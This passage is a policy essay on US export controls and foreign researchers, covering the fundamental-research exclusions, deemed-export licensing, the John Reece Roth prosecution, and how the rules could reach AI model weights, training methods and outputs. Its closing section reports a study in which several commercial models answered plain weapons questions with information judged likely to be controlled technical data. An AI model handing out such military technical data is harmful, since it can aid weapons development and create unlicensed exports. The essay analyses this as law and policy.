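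The directive still seems to be federal policy in 2026, as no administration appears to have withdrawn it. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told the armed services that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" when fundamental research needed control, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) described the directive as still in effect.

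It only instructs federal agencies about research they fund, though, and a president could replace it without asking Congress. It does not protect a model that a company trains with its own money. Classification is limited too. President Obama's order on it, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

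### What the exclusions cover

The Commerce Department's version is the simpler of the two. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the EAR do not apply to the results of such research if the researchers intend to publish them. The bureau has explained in an FAQ that the research qualifies even if no journal accepts it. A professor can therefore discuss these results with a foreign student before they are published.

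The State Department's exclusion for fundamental research is narrower than the Commerce Department's. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) counts fundamental research as public-domain information only at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that the EAR have no such requirement, so a company laboratory can sometimes use the Commerce exclusion but never the State one. The same guidance warns that unpublished results may not count as public domain under ITAR until a government agency approves their release. This reading is cautious, because the rule covers results that researchers "ordinarily" publish, but a university lawyer might well follow it.

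Teaching is protected separately. ITAR excludes commonly taught principles. According to Ohio University's *Exclusions from ITAR and EAR*, the EAR exclude information that an instructor releases in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory. A lecture course on training language models would qualify if it is in the catalogue and open to students in the usual way. Supervising a thesis that uses a company's confidential code probably would not, even if the professor covers similar ideas in the course.

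ITAR also has an exemption for university employees, and UT Martin's *Licenses and Exclusions* says the EAR has no counterpart. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993), a university may disclose unclassified technical data in the United States to a foreign person who is its genuine, full-time, regular employee. The employee must keep a permanent home in the United States throughout the job and must not be a national of a country to which ITAR prohibits exports. The university must also warn the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons without State Department approval.

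A Canadian professor with a permanent post can meet these conditions. Most of the people the 1981 letters concerned could not, since a visiting scholar such as Qi was not a regular employee with a permanent home in the United States. A graduate student with a part-time assistantship would not qualify either. Only an institution of higher learning can use the exemption, so an AI company could not rely on it for its own staff.

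### How a contract can forfeit the exclusion

Universities often let a sponsor review a paper before publication, and the EAR allow this for limited purposes. The sponsor may check that the paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers. Researchers may also accept a temporary delay to protect patent rights. If the sponsor can block the paper for any other reason, the results no longer count as intended for publication, and they lose the exclusion until the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it.

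A limit on who may work on the project can have the same effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists restrictions on non-citizens' participation among the "specific national security controls" that the government may attach to funding. Results from such a project qualify for the exclusion only if the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A general reminder to obey the export laws is not such a control. If Larry Sumney's preference for "only US citizens" on the VHSIC programme had been a contract term under today's rules, it would have taken the research outside the ordinary exclusion.

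The text is less explicit about private sponsors. The EAR definition requires that researchers have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons", and universities treat a company's veto over foreign staff as a serious risk. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* lists citizenship limits among the contract terms that staff must review. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that keeping foreign nationals off a project to satisfy a sponsor can remove the exclusion and expose the investigator and the university to penalties. A professor who excludes a foreign student as a precaution may therefore bring the project under the rules.

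The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a laboratory controlled technology for the research, that technology remains controlled. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from the national laboratory that Stanford operates, makes the same point about controlled software. If the exclusion covered inputs, a company could give a controlled design to anyone by calling the transfer a research project.

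But universities find this line hard to manage. The National Academies committee estimated in 2016 that a major research university may own 100,000 or more instruments and buy thousands more each year. Staff have to check instruments, components and manuals against the control lists, and the university may settle for an inferior item to avoid needing a licence. The committee thought this might conflict with the spirit of Directive 189, which promised freedom in the *conduct* of research as well as its reporting.

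### One AI project, run two ways

Suppose a university group is studying why large training runs become unstable. A federal grant pays for the work and puts no limits on publication or staff. Several students are on temporary visas, and the group plans to release a paper and its code.

The professor can show these students draft code and unpublished results without a licence under the EAR, and doesn't need to check their nationalities before a group meeting. Results from failed experiments should also be exempt, even if they are never written up, because the EAR treat results as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them.

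Suppose an AI company offers the group its unpublished training code under a confidentiality agreement. The code did not arise from the group's research, so the exclusion does not cover it. The students may not need a licence to see it, but the university has to check, and must keep the code off the group's shared server until it has done so.

The group's own findings remain exempt if it can publish them. The company may check the draft for its own code, but if it also insists on approving the conclusions, the findings become subject to the EAR, and so does any explanation of them to a foreign student. The same thing happens without a sponsor if the professor decides to keep the best method secret and found a company. Either decision can end the exemption even if the research and the people involved stay the same.

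Most of the valuable work at a frontier AI company resembles the second version of the project. A company's researchers can use the EAR exclusion for work they are free to publish, but secret training methods are proprietary research, which falls outside the definitions of fundamental research in both Directive 189 and the EAR.

A company could, however, take a secret method outside the EAR by publishing it. It may therefore be free to describe the method to the whole world when it would need a licence to explain it privately to one foreign employee. This makes some sense, because companies rarely give away the methods that matter most to them, but it means the rules protect a secret only as long as its owner wants to keep it.

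The Corson panel's four tests would give a less certain answer for frontier training methods. These methods would probably pass the first two tests, because they can move quickly from an idea to a working model and are dual-use production techniques. The third test, military benefit, is harder to judge. To apply the fourth, an official would have to know whether a laboratory abroad already had the same method, which is difficult when neither the domestic nor the foreign laboratory publishes.

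### Free speech and cryptography

Exempting published work also helps the export rules avoid their most obvious constitutional problem. According to the National Academies, the Corson panel wrote that scientists "have broad constitutional rights to disseminate information domestically", and that in practice anything available in the United States is also available abroad. The panel did not try to define the exact limits of those rights. Stopping a scientist from publishing her own paper is plainly closer to censorship than stopping her from showing a company's confidential code to a colleague, which is mostly what the deemed export rule does.

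Cryptographers had already run into the problem, because ITAR treated cryptography as a munition. The National Security Agency worried that publishing new encryption methods might violate the AECA. Wallerstein recounts that after several years of argument, a study group created by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary trial in which the agency would invite authors to submit papers before publication. An author who disagreed with the agency's comments could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the agency and three by the president's science adviser.

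After hearing from two leading cryptographers, Martin Hellman of Stanford and Ronald Rivest of MIT, the Corson panel concluded that the arrangement was unlikely to work in most other fields because cryptography was unusual. The arrangement also left open what the government could do if an author refused to take part. Encryption kept a special status under the civilian rules, too. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that published information is not subject to the EAR, except for encryption code.

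### Attempts to narrow the exclusion

In 2015 the State Department proposed new ITAR definitions, including a separate one for the products of fundamental research. The National Academies committee objected that the proposed treatment of prepublication review "would completely undermine" the exclusion. The current ITAR text does not include that separate definition and still treats fundamental research as part of the public domain.

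More recent pressure has come from Congress, mainly over China. In December 2023 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adopted a bipartisan report that accused China of exploiting American openness to steal intellectual property (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). Its proposals included a ban on research with Chinese entities involved in military research and development (Taylor, 2023). The committee also wanted research institutions to get a licence before using any export-controlled item with "a clear and distinct national security nexus" in a collaboration with an entity from a foreign adversary (Computing Research Association, 2024).

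The licence proposal concerns research tools, which the exclusion does not cover. Universities would have to do more checking, but their published results would remain exempt. A later report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, *From Ph.D. to PLA*, criticises the idea of the exclusion more directly. The committee argued that research called "fundamental" can still do harm, and that the label makes it "more easily exploitable". It cited research funded by the Defense Department that it said had helped Chinese military programmes in hypersonics, explosives and AI.

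This charge is more serious than anything the Corson panel could document, but parts of it call for different remedies. If a foreign military benefits from published papers, keeping students out of the laboratory will not stop it from reading them. The agency would have to classify the research or decline to fund it. If students take home skills that no paper contains, limiting who takes part might help.

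The Stanford Daily's *Chinese access to University research prompts debate over inclusion, national security* (2019) describes a case of the second kind. Chaofan Zhang, a graduate of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, did physics research at Stanford for three years from 2014. He then returned to his old university and told Chinese-language media that he wanted to "devote all his energy to the military". Stanford replied that he had worked on the basic physics of thin films, unrelated to any military application, and that the work was open to publication. Both accounts can be true. The exclusion depends on what happens to the results, not on how much a researcher learns while producing them.

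Universities have responded to earlier proposals by stressing the harm to research. In 2016, Stanford and 61 other institutions wrote to the State Department opposing limits on international students' participation in security-related research and warning of "disastrous consequences". The National Academies committee reported that some researchers had dropped projects rather than deal with licences, though it admitted that such losses were hard to document. By 2019, according to The Stanford Daily, universities were resisting new restrictions less. Kathryn Moler, Stanford's dean of research, accepted that the government had legitimate security concerns and asked it to tailor its measures carefully.

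Phayul's *US lawmakers introduce bills to cut federal funding to universities* (June 2026) reported a different approach, which is to cut federal funding to universities with links to the Chinese Communist Party. This would put pressure on those universities without changing the export rules. The EAR exclusion still has the wording Commerce adopted in June 2016.

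## Nationality tests, licences and prosecutions

If no exemption applies, a foreign researcher's access depends on which country the law treats as the destination of the export. The State and Commerce Departments determine this differently, so one may treat a person as only Canadian while the other treats the same person as both Canadian and Chinese.

Suppose an engineer grew up in China as a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen and now works on a temporary visa for an American company that makes infrared cameras. The technology for the company's civilian camera is on the Commerce Control List, and the technology for its military camera is on the Munitions List. She has no green card or protected status, so she is a foreign person under both sets of rules.

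### Which country receives the export

Under a rule on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, Commerce treats a release in the United States as an export only to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For the engineer, this is Canada. Few dual-use technologies need a licence for Canada, so she can probably start work on the civilian camera straight away.

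The State Department counts every citizenship a person has ever had. Under the ITAR text in the legal database Lexaris, a release is an export to all countries where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Showing the engineer a drawing of the military camera is therefore an export to both Canada and China. The United States has a long-standing policy of refusing arms export licences for China, so the company would probably not get one, even if she has lived in Toronto for 20 years and has no remaining ties to China.

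The ITAR definition counts past citizenships but not past permanent residence. Birthplace is not part of the test either, although the State Department used to consider it. Someone who was born in Shanghai to Canadian parents and never held Chinese citizenship would count as Canadian under both sets of rules.

| Foreign national in the United States | Destination under the EAR | Destination under ITAR |
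|---|---|---|
| Former Chinese citizen, now a Canadian citizen | Canada | Canada and China |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain | Britain | Britain and India |
| French citizen who later also became a Lebanese citizen | Lebanon | France and Lebanon |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None (not a foreign person) | None (not a foreign person) |

Commerce's test is simpler, but a person's status under it can still be uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, explain that an employer can then ask the bureau to decide where the person's stronger ties lie. The bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

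A foreign researcher's employer can trigger a licence requirement even when their nationality does not. The FAQs describe an Indian manager on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. An American company wants to discuss with him proprietary technology that it could normally share with Indians without a licence. It needs a licence in this case because he still works for the listed organisation and the release counts as a transfer to his employer. If he had left that job, the company would need a licence only for technology that requires one for India.

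In February 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting past citizenships. The law firm WSGR gave the example of a Haitian who becomes a Canadian citizen. Under the proposal, that person would still have counted as both Haitian and Canadian for ITAR purposes unless they renounced their Haitian citizenship. The camera engineer would have benefited more easily, because China does not recognise dual nationality and its citizens generally lose their Chinese citizenship when they naturalise elsewhere.

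According to WSGR, the State Department had concluded that it did not need to consider prior citizenships, but the ITAR definition still counted them in September 2026. The department has made narrower allowances for close allies. A final rule published in the Federal Register in December 2025 describes a provision for transfers of classified defence articles to dual nationals of Britain or Australia and another country. Canada got faster licence processing.

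### The risk of screening too much

To apply these tests, an employer must know a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence for Commerce, and a history that may go back to childhood for the State Department. One employer told the bureau that equal employment rules barred it from asking staff for this information. Officials replied in the Deemed Export FAQs that the details normally came from a CV or a background check, and that the EAR did not regulate hiring. The reply gave employers little help, because few people list former citizenships on a CV.

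Hiring only US citizens might be easier for a company, but it risks violating the federal law that restricts hiring discrimination by citizenship and national origin. Both sets of export rules take their definition of a "protected individual" from that law. Refugees and green card holders are not foreign persons under ITAR, so a company that turns them away because of ITAR has misread it.

The engineer is in a weaker position than the refugee. ITAR gives the company a legal reason to keep her off the military camera, but export law gives it no reason to keep her off the civilian one because of her former Chinese nationality. If the company bars her from both to be safe, it loses her work on a project she could lawfully have joined, and she may have grounds to complain.

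The conflict is sharper for companies abroad. WSGR warned that human rights laws may prohibit a European manufacturer of ITAR-controlled products from asking employees about nationality at all. It named Australia and Canada among the other places where complying with ITAR could break local law.

### The application and the wait

If the engineer has a colleague whose only citizenship is Chinese, even the civilian camera may require a licence for that colleague. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* guidance gives the release of infrared camera technology to a Chinese national as its example.

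The employer often has to consider this before the new employee arrives, because Form I-129, which employers file for many kinds of work visa, includes a certification about deemed exports. An employer that says a licence is necessary must keep the technology from the employee until it obtains the licence.

The application asks for a good deal of personal data, including the employee's citizenship and country of origin. The Deemed Export FAQs justify this by arguing that there is "no more effective way" of disclosing design know-how than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. The Corson panel had the same worry about long immersion in a project. Commerce may also require a technology control plan, which is the employer's written rules for keeping the information secure.

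For the military camera, the company would apply to the State Department instead. An "empowered official" must sign the application. Under ITAR, this must be a US person employed by the company or a subsidiary, who understands the penalties for violations and can refuse to sign without reprisal. The licence covers a specific article or service, so it does not automatically allow the employee to move to another military project when the first one ends.

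At Commerce, a licensing officer checks the technology's classification, its proposed use and whether the recipient may have it. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the bureau has nine calendar days for its first review. It may then refer the application to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a higher one. The bureau must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though the count can pause while it waits for the applicant to answer.

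Until then, the company is paying someone who can't do part of the job. It also has to keep him away from the relevant meetings, files and test equipment, and his colleagues have to remember what they aren't allowed to tell him.

The average wait has become longer. In fiscal 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives about 30,500 applications and an average of 62 days for calendar 2025. Applications involving China have done worse. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the government approved 69.9% of them in fiscal 2022 and took about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all applications. The remaining 30.1% includes both refusals and applications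 that officials returned without a decision.

All of these figures mix shipments of goods with deemed exports, so they are only a rough guide to how long the Chinese engineer would wait. They may also understate the wait, because an average for completed applications leaves out those still pending, some of which have been pending for a long time.

The bureau pointed out that 62 days was well within the 90-day limit and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Its critics compare the 62 days with the figure for 2023. According to a letter of complaint sent to the bureau's leadership in July 2026 and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff and the bureau was reportedly holding some routine applications indefinitely.

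The US-China Business Council, a trade group, asked its members about deemed exports that same month. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 35% cited delays in deemed export licences. Companies also described rejections they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals and difficulty staffing research projects. But only about 20 companies answered the question, so 35% is about seven companies, and the council's members have an interest in looser controls. Zheng also found that 31% of companies had export licences of some kind pending for one to two years. If a deemed export licence took that long, the wait would use up at least half of a researcher's two-year contract.

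### Who checks the employers

A licensing officer can review only the applications that employers send in. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024) describes an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general that examined the licensing process and what happens outside it. The auditors took a statistical sample of 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS had approved over five years and found none approved contrary to the regulations.

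They were much less satisfied with deemed exports that needed no licence. In October 2022 the government imposed new controls on advanced computing and chip-making technology for China, but it excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirement. An American chip company could therefore share this technology with Chinese nationals on its staff in the United States without applying for a licence. It remained illegal for either the company or its employees to send the technology to China without permission.

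The government had chosen this after a review that included the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Officials told the auditors that the national security benefit of foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully pass the technology on. They also thought licensing could damage American companies' innovation and technological lead. When the bureau asked for public comments, most respondents supported the exclusion, warning that licensing would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt project planning.

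The inspector general's office took no position on that decision. It complained that the bureau relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking foreign employees' access and had no programme to assess whether those systems worked. Officials answered that companies limited access, vetted employees and used nondisclosure agreements, and had good reason to, since a leak could threaten the business. This argument is persuasive for a company's most valuable secrets, but less so for technology that would help a foreign military more than a commercial rival, because the company would bear less of the loss from a leak.

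The auditors recommended that the bureau do more to reduce the risk, perhaps through a formal plan. The bureau at first declined to write one, but in August 2024 it accepted the recommendation and said it would contact more of the affected companies.

In fiscal 2025, the bureau carried out 1,786 post-shipment verifications, which help it find out what happened to exported goods. Conversations cannot be checked this way, so officials are more likely to learn of an illegal one from a colleague, an email or a document found in someone's luggage.

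### John Reece Roth

The case of John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, involved all of these. (He is not the Bernard Roth who was to host Nikolay Umnov at Stanford.) Judge Martin (2011) set out the facts in *USA v. John Roth, et al*, the federal appeals court opinion that upheld Roth's conviction.

Roth was an expert on plasmas, or ionised gases. He and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had published a paper on how plasma devices could affect the flow of air. Sherman was a principal of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority share. In May 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to design plasma actuators, devices that could help control the flight of small military drones. Roth joined as a consultant.

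Around that time, Sherman told Roth that the Air Force was paying with "6.2" funds, its budget category for applied research. Roth knew this implied that the work would fall under export controls. The company then won a second phase, in which it would test the actuators in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that this phase was subject to export controls. Both the contract and the subcontract incorporated federal regulations that prohibited foreign nationals from working on the project.

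Roth nevertheless proposed two of his graduate assistants for it, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese national named Xin Dai. When Sherman objected to Dai, they agreed to split the work. Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company, while Dai would work at the university without access to it. Bonds later testified that Dai's citizenship was the main reason for the split. But Roth didn't think Dai needed to be kept from the data, and Dai eventually got the company's weekly reports.

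In the autumn of 2005 the project installed a test device called the Force Stand in laboratories at both the company and the university. Dai worked with it, and Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian national and another of Roth's graduate students, had access to it several times. A Defense Department witness testified that the stand was itself a defence article because it was designed specifically to collect data for a military project.

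As Dai neared the end of his doctorate, Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. Sherman resisted again, so Roth turned to a university administrator, who referred him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon looked into it and told him by email and telephone that the data was controlled. Dai came off the project. Witherspoon also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming lecture trip to China, and Sherman got him to agree not to.

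On May 16, 2006, Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, further reports on a flash drive and a laptop containing a proposal for another defence project. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing's weapons division, and all but one of its pages carried an export control marking. Nobody opened the electronic files in China. But Roth had Dai send him a paper containing data from the project through a Chinese professor's email address, and in 2007 he also gave Nourgostar access to the paper.

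A grand jury indicted Roth and Atmospheric in May 2008. That September a jury convicted Roth of one count of conspiracy, 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one count of wire fraud. The counts covered both what he took to China and what he let the students see in Knoxville. The indictment did not name the university.

### Why the exemptions did not help him

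Roth was partly right about the public domain. He could have taught Dai the general physics of plasma actuators or given him the published paper. The weekly reports were different because they contained unpublished data from the development of a particular military system.

The exclusion for fundamental research did not apply either, because the Air Force contract controlled who could see the results and Roth had accepted this in writing. The exemption for a university's regular employees also could not have covered two graduate students from China and Iran.

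On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet about a weapon. The plan was to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft first, and he had left before anyone put them on a military drone. The court rejected this argument because ITAR covers information needed for design and development as well as the finished article, and the eventual purpose was military. Roth could argue about whether his data fell within the Munitions List, but not about what belonged on the list, because the AECA bars courts from reviewing the government's designations.

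### What counts as wilful

The AECA punishes only people who violate it "willfully", and the appeals court had not yet decided what this meant. Roth wanted the jury to acquit him unless the government proved he knew that the items were on the Munitions List. The government argued that he only had to know that his conduct was unlawful. Other federal appeals courts had mostly sided with the government, though the Eighth Circuit had approved a jury instruction closer to Roth's in 1987.

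The court relied on *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about selling guns without a licence. *Bryan* held that, for a conviction, the seller only had to know he was breaking the law. It distinguished gun dealing from complicated tax and banking rules, which might trap people who did not know they were doing anything wrong. Judge Martin thought the AECA was more like the gun law. He wrote that exporters of defence articles are "educated parties with atypical access" to military technology. The government therefore had to prove that Roth knew his action was unlawful, but not that he knew what was on the list.

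That reasoning fits a professor with Boeing's weapons data on his laptop better than it fits a student who has used a test stand. The ruling still protects people who make honest mistakes. The trial judge had told the jury that conduct was not wilful if it resulted from negligence, accident or a good-faith belief that it was lawful. Roth's difficulty was that so many people had warned him. The prosecutors would have had less evidence of what he knew if he had never spoken to Witherspoon.

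The proposal on the laptop was the hardest issue to decide. Roth said he had not opened the file and could not have known its contents until after he came home. The court held that the jury could infer his knowledge, because he had discussed Boeing's information with Sherman and knew it was controlled. The rules for travel differ from those for a laboratory visit, because taking technical data out of the country is an export even if nobody reads it.

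### How the case differs from the 1981 letters

The State Department's letters about Qi Yulu named no controlled project and no contract that barred him, so Minnesota was free to refuse. In Roth's case, the Air Force had set the restriction before the second phase began, and Roth had signed it.

The universities' role had also changed. By 2006 Tennessee employed someone to do part of the security work that President Magrath had refused to take on at Minnesota, and she reached the right answer. But she had no practical way to inspect Roth's luggage or to know what he showed a student in the laboratory, so compliance still depended on Roth, who thought the restriction was unnecessary.

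### The usual penalties

Criminal cases about technical data are a small part of export enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025, mostly for moving physical goods, such as guns to Mexico or electronics to Russia. The listed case closest to Roth's is Yuksel Senbol's. She received 15 months in prison for a scheme that sent data related to Air Force technology to a foreign national, and she was also convicted of fraud and money laundering.

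Officials can impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone acted wilfully. The bureau imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, almost nine-tenths of it on Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design tools. Cadence agreed to pay $95.3 million, with half suspended while the company paid a related criminal penalty. It had supplied hardware, software and chip-design technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was using an alias.

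Other penalties were far smaller. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, paid $500,000 for shipping about $17 million of silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company without authorisation. The Indium Corporation paid $180,000 over less than $100,000 of solder products sent to Russia. The bureau issued 455 warning letters that year and completed 53 civil enforcement actions, several of which carried no fine.

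## Which parts of frontier AI know-how the export rules can reach

John Reece Roth had signed a contract that restricted his data, but researchers at AI companies rarely have such clear notice of what is restricted. The Commerce Control List has had no entry for AI model weights since November 2026. To restrict a model, officials have to create a new entry or write to the company directly, as they did to Anthropic in June 2026.

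How well a new entry would work depends on which part of the know-how it covers. An employer has to be able to tell whether it owns something the entry covers, and when a foreign employee has received it. This is easiest for weights, because they are files, and hardest for skill. The table shows how the Commerce rules apply to each part.

| Part | Can a control list describe it? | What counts as a release | Does publication free it? | How anyone would notice a breach |
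|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, by the computing power used in training | Giving someone the file or a password to it | Yes | Access logs, large outgoing transfers |
| Source code | Partly, by what the program does | Showing it on a screen, opening the code store | Yes, except some encryption code | Access logs |
| Training methods and unpublished results | Only loosely | Explaining them in speech or writing | Yes | A colleague's report, a stray message |
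| A model's outputs | Only by subject, under existing entries | An answer that contains controlled information | Yes, if the same information is already public | Logs of prompts and answers, if an expert reads them |
| Use over the internet | Not as an item in itself | Disputed | Yes, if the developer publishes the model | Account records, which users can falsify |
| Skill | No | Only explaining something controlled | Not applicable | Probably nobody would |

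### Weights and the January 2025 rule

The government has put model weights on the list once. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not release the weights.

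The bureau chose weights because they are the valuable product of training. Outsiders can often find a model's basic architecture and supporting code in public documents, or reverse engineer them with less effort than training a new model. The bureau also worried that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. Its reasoning is less convincing for a company's secret training methods. A method that halved the computing power needed for a training run would be very useful to a rival short of chips, and a control on weights would not stop it from spreading.

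The bureau separated the most advanced models from the rest by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, the rule did not control closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, but 20,000 of them working together would take about 58 days.

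A developer can work this number out from its own records, and an inspector could roughly check it against the number of chips and the length of the run. The number is a much less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations as they find more efficient methods. Those models would fall outside the control unless the bureau lowered the threshold.

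A company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country, including allies. Officials were to consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures that the recipient had agreed to. A licence exception covered companies in 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, as long as their headquarters and ultimate parent companies were also in those places. According to King & Spalding, the control also covered weights produced abroad with advanced chips based on American technology.

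Published weights needed no licence. The rule also placed no new limits on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A customer abroad could therefore use a model freely even if the company would have needed a licence to store the weights in that customer's country.

For foreign staff, the most important detail was the letter E in "4E091". On the Commerce list, E marks technology and D marks software. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, and weights are somewhat like object code, since a machine runs them and people can learn little from reading them. If the bureau had classed them that way, an engineer on a temporary visa could have held the whole file without an export taking place. The bureau brought them under the rule by classing them as technology. The practical effect on employees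 depends on the exceptions officials make, which can be generous. In 2022, for example, officials left Chinese nationals at American chip companies out of the new licence requirement.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), notes that the new rule took effect on November 19 and removed entry 4E091, though it kept a few of the older rule's provisions on chips. Because the older rule was never enforced, there is no record of how officials would have judged an application to share weights.

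Unpublished weights are still "subject to the EAR", as nearly everything in the United States is. For example, a company may not freely send them to an organisation on the Entity List. But no general rule now applies specifically to unpublished weights.

If officials restored the entry, weights would be the easiest part of the know-how to guard. The files are large, few people need to copy them, and a company can log every attempt to open them. These logs are more useful for detecting theft than deemed exports, because they don't show whether an engineer who opens a file for her job is American or Chinese. To detect a deemed export, the company would have to link the logs to its records of citizenship and residence.

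### Source code and training methods

The law covers source code more clearly, because the definition of a deemed export names it. Deciding which code to list is harder. An AI company's programs usually combine public software, which the EAR exclude, with the company's own additions. An entry for "source code for training advanced models" would cover only those additions, and someone would have to separate them from the rest. The company could then hide the listed parts from some of its engineers, but engineers who can't read part of a program will have trouble finding out why it fails.

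Training methods are harder to describe in a control list than chips are. According to the bureau, the entry for advanced chips covers a chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, or one with a performance of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. An exporter can check these figures against a data sheet. Nobody has a similar figure for a way of choosing training data or keeping a large training run stable.

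Officials could instead define methods by their result, as technology for training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company would then know which projects the rule covered, but not which remarks about those projects. In one meeting about such a project, one person might repeat something from a textbook, and another might describe a published technique with a small unpublished change. A third might briefly mention that the company tried the change last year and it didn't work, which could save a rival months of work.

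Another difficulty is the definition of technology, which the law firm Mayer Brown discusses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 Act defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, while the regulations say "required". Both definitions tie the information to an item. A secret method for training a model is presumably technology for that model, but it would not need a licence on that basis unless officials had listed the model, its weights or the method itself. With 4E091 gone, no entry obviously covers such a method.

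Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use an existing holding category, 0Y521, to publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. Every developer would then know where the limits were. Officials could also add related methods, but listing them would not make them easier to recognise in conversation.

AI companies already use passwords, confidentiality agreements and lists of who may see which project to keep closed weights and many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so they would not have to build every safeguard from scratch. But these measures mostly keep information from outsiders and from employees who don't need it for their work. A deemed export rule would treat two members of the same team differently even when both need the information, and a project's access list doesn't show which of them hold green cards.

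### What a model produces

A model can also produce controlled information that nobody at the company has seen. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam and Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue that the export laws already apply to such output. Both ITAR and the EAR define controlled information by its content and purpose, so a detailed drawing of a missile guidance system is technical data whether an engineer or a model drew it.

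The Law Reform Institute tested this with the help of an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items belonged on the Munitions List. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that the testers judged likely to count as technical data in at least one category.

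Khawam and Schnabel present this as a proof of concept. The institute did not publish the categories, to avoid helping people evade the rules, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. Accuracy may also matter legally, because technical data has to be "required for" a defence article, and a drawing of a part that could never work arguably does not meet that test.

If a model's answer is controlled, Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is most likely the company that built the model and gave the user access, at least when one company did both, because the user is the one receiving the information. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. A criminal case would be much harder to bring, because a company surprised by its model's answer, unlike Roth, would not know that the disclosure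 was unlawful.

AI developers test new models internally to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon. Surprise at a good answer is a weaker excuse in these tests, because the company runs them thinking that one is possible. Suppose a French engineer on a temporary visa runs such a test and asks an unreleased model to improve a guidance system. If the model refuses or gives a useless answer, the engineer receives no technical data. If it gives a good one, the engineer may have received technical data, and the company may have made an unlicensed export to France.

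Khawam and Schnabel point out that internal models may be more capable than public ones and may not yet have their safeguards, which makes controlled answers more likely. The engineer's employer also cannot classify an answer before the engineer reads it, because the answer does not exist until the model generates it. The professor, by contrast, could find out whether the image intensifier drawings were controlled before showing them to a visitor.

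Models learn largely from public text, and the export rules do not control public information. Khawam and Schnabel accept that many of a model's answers are therefore not controlled, but they give three reasons why some may be.

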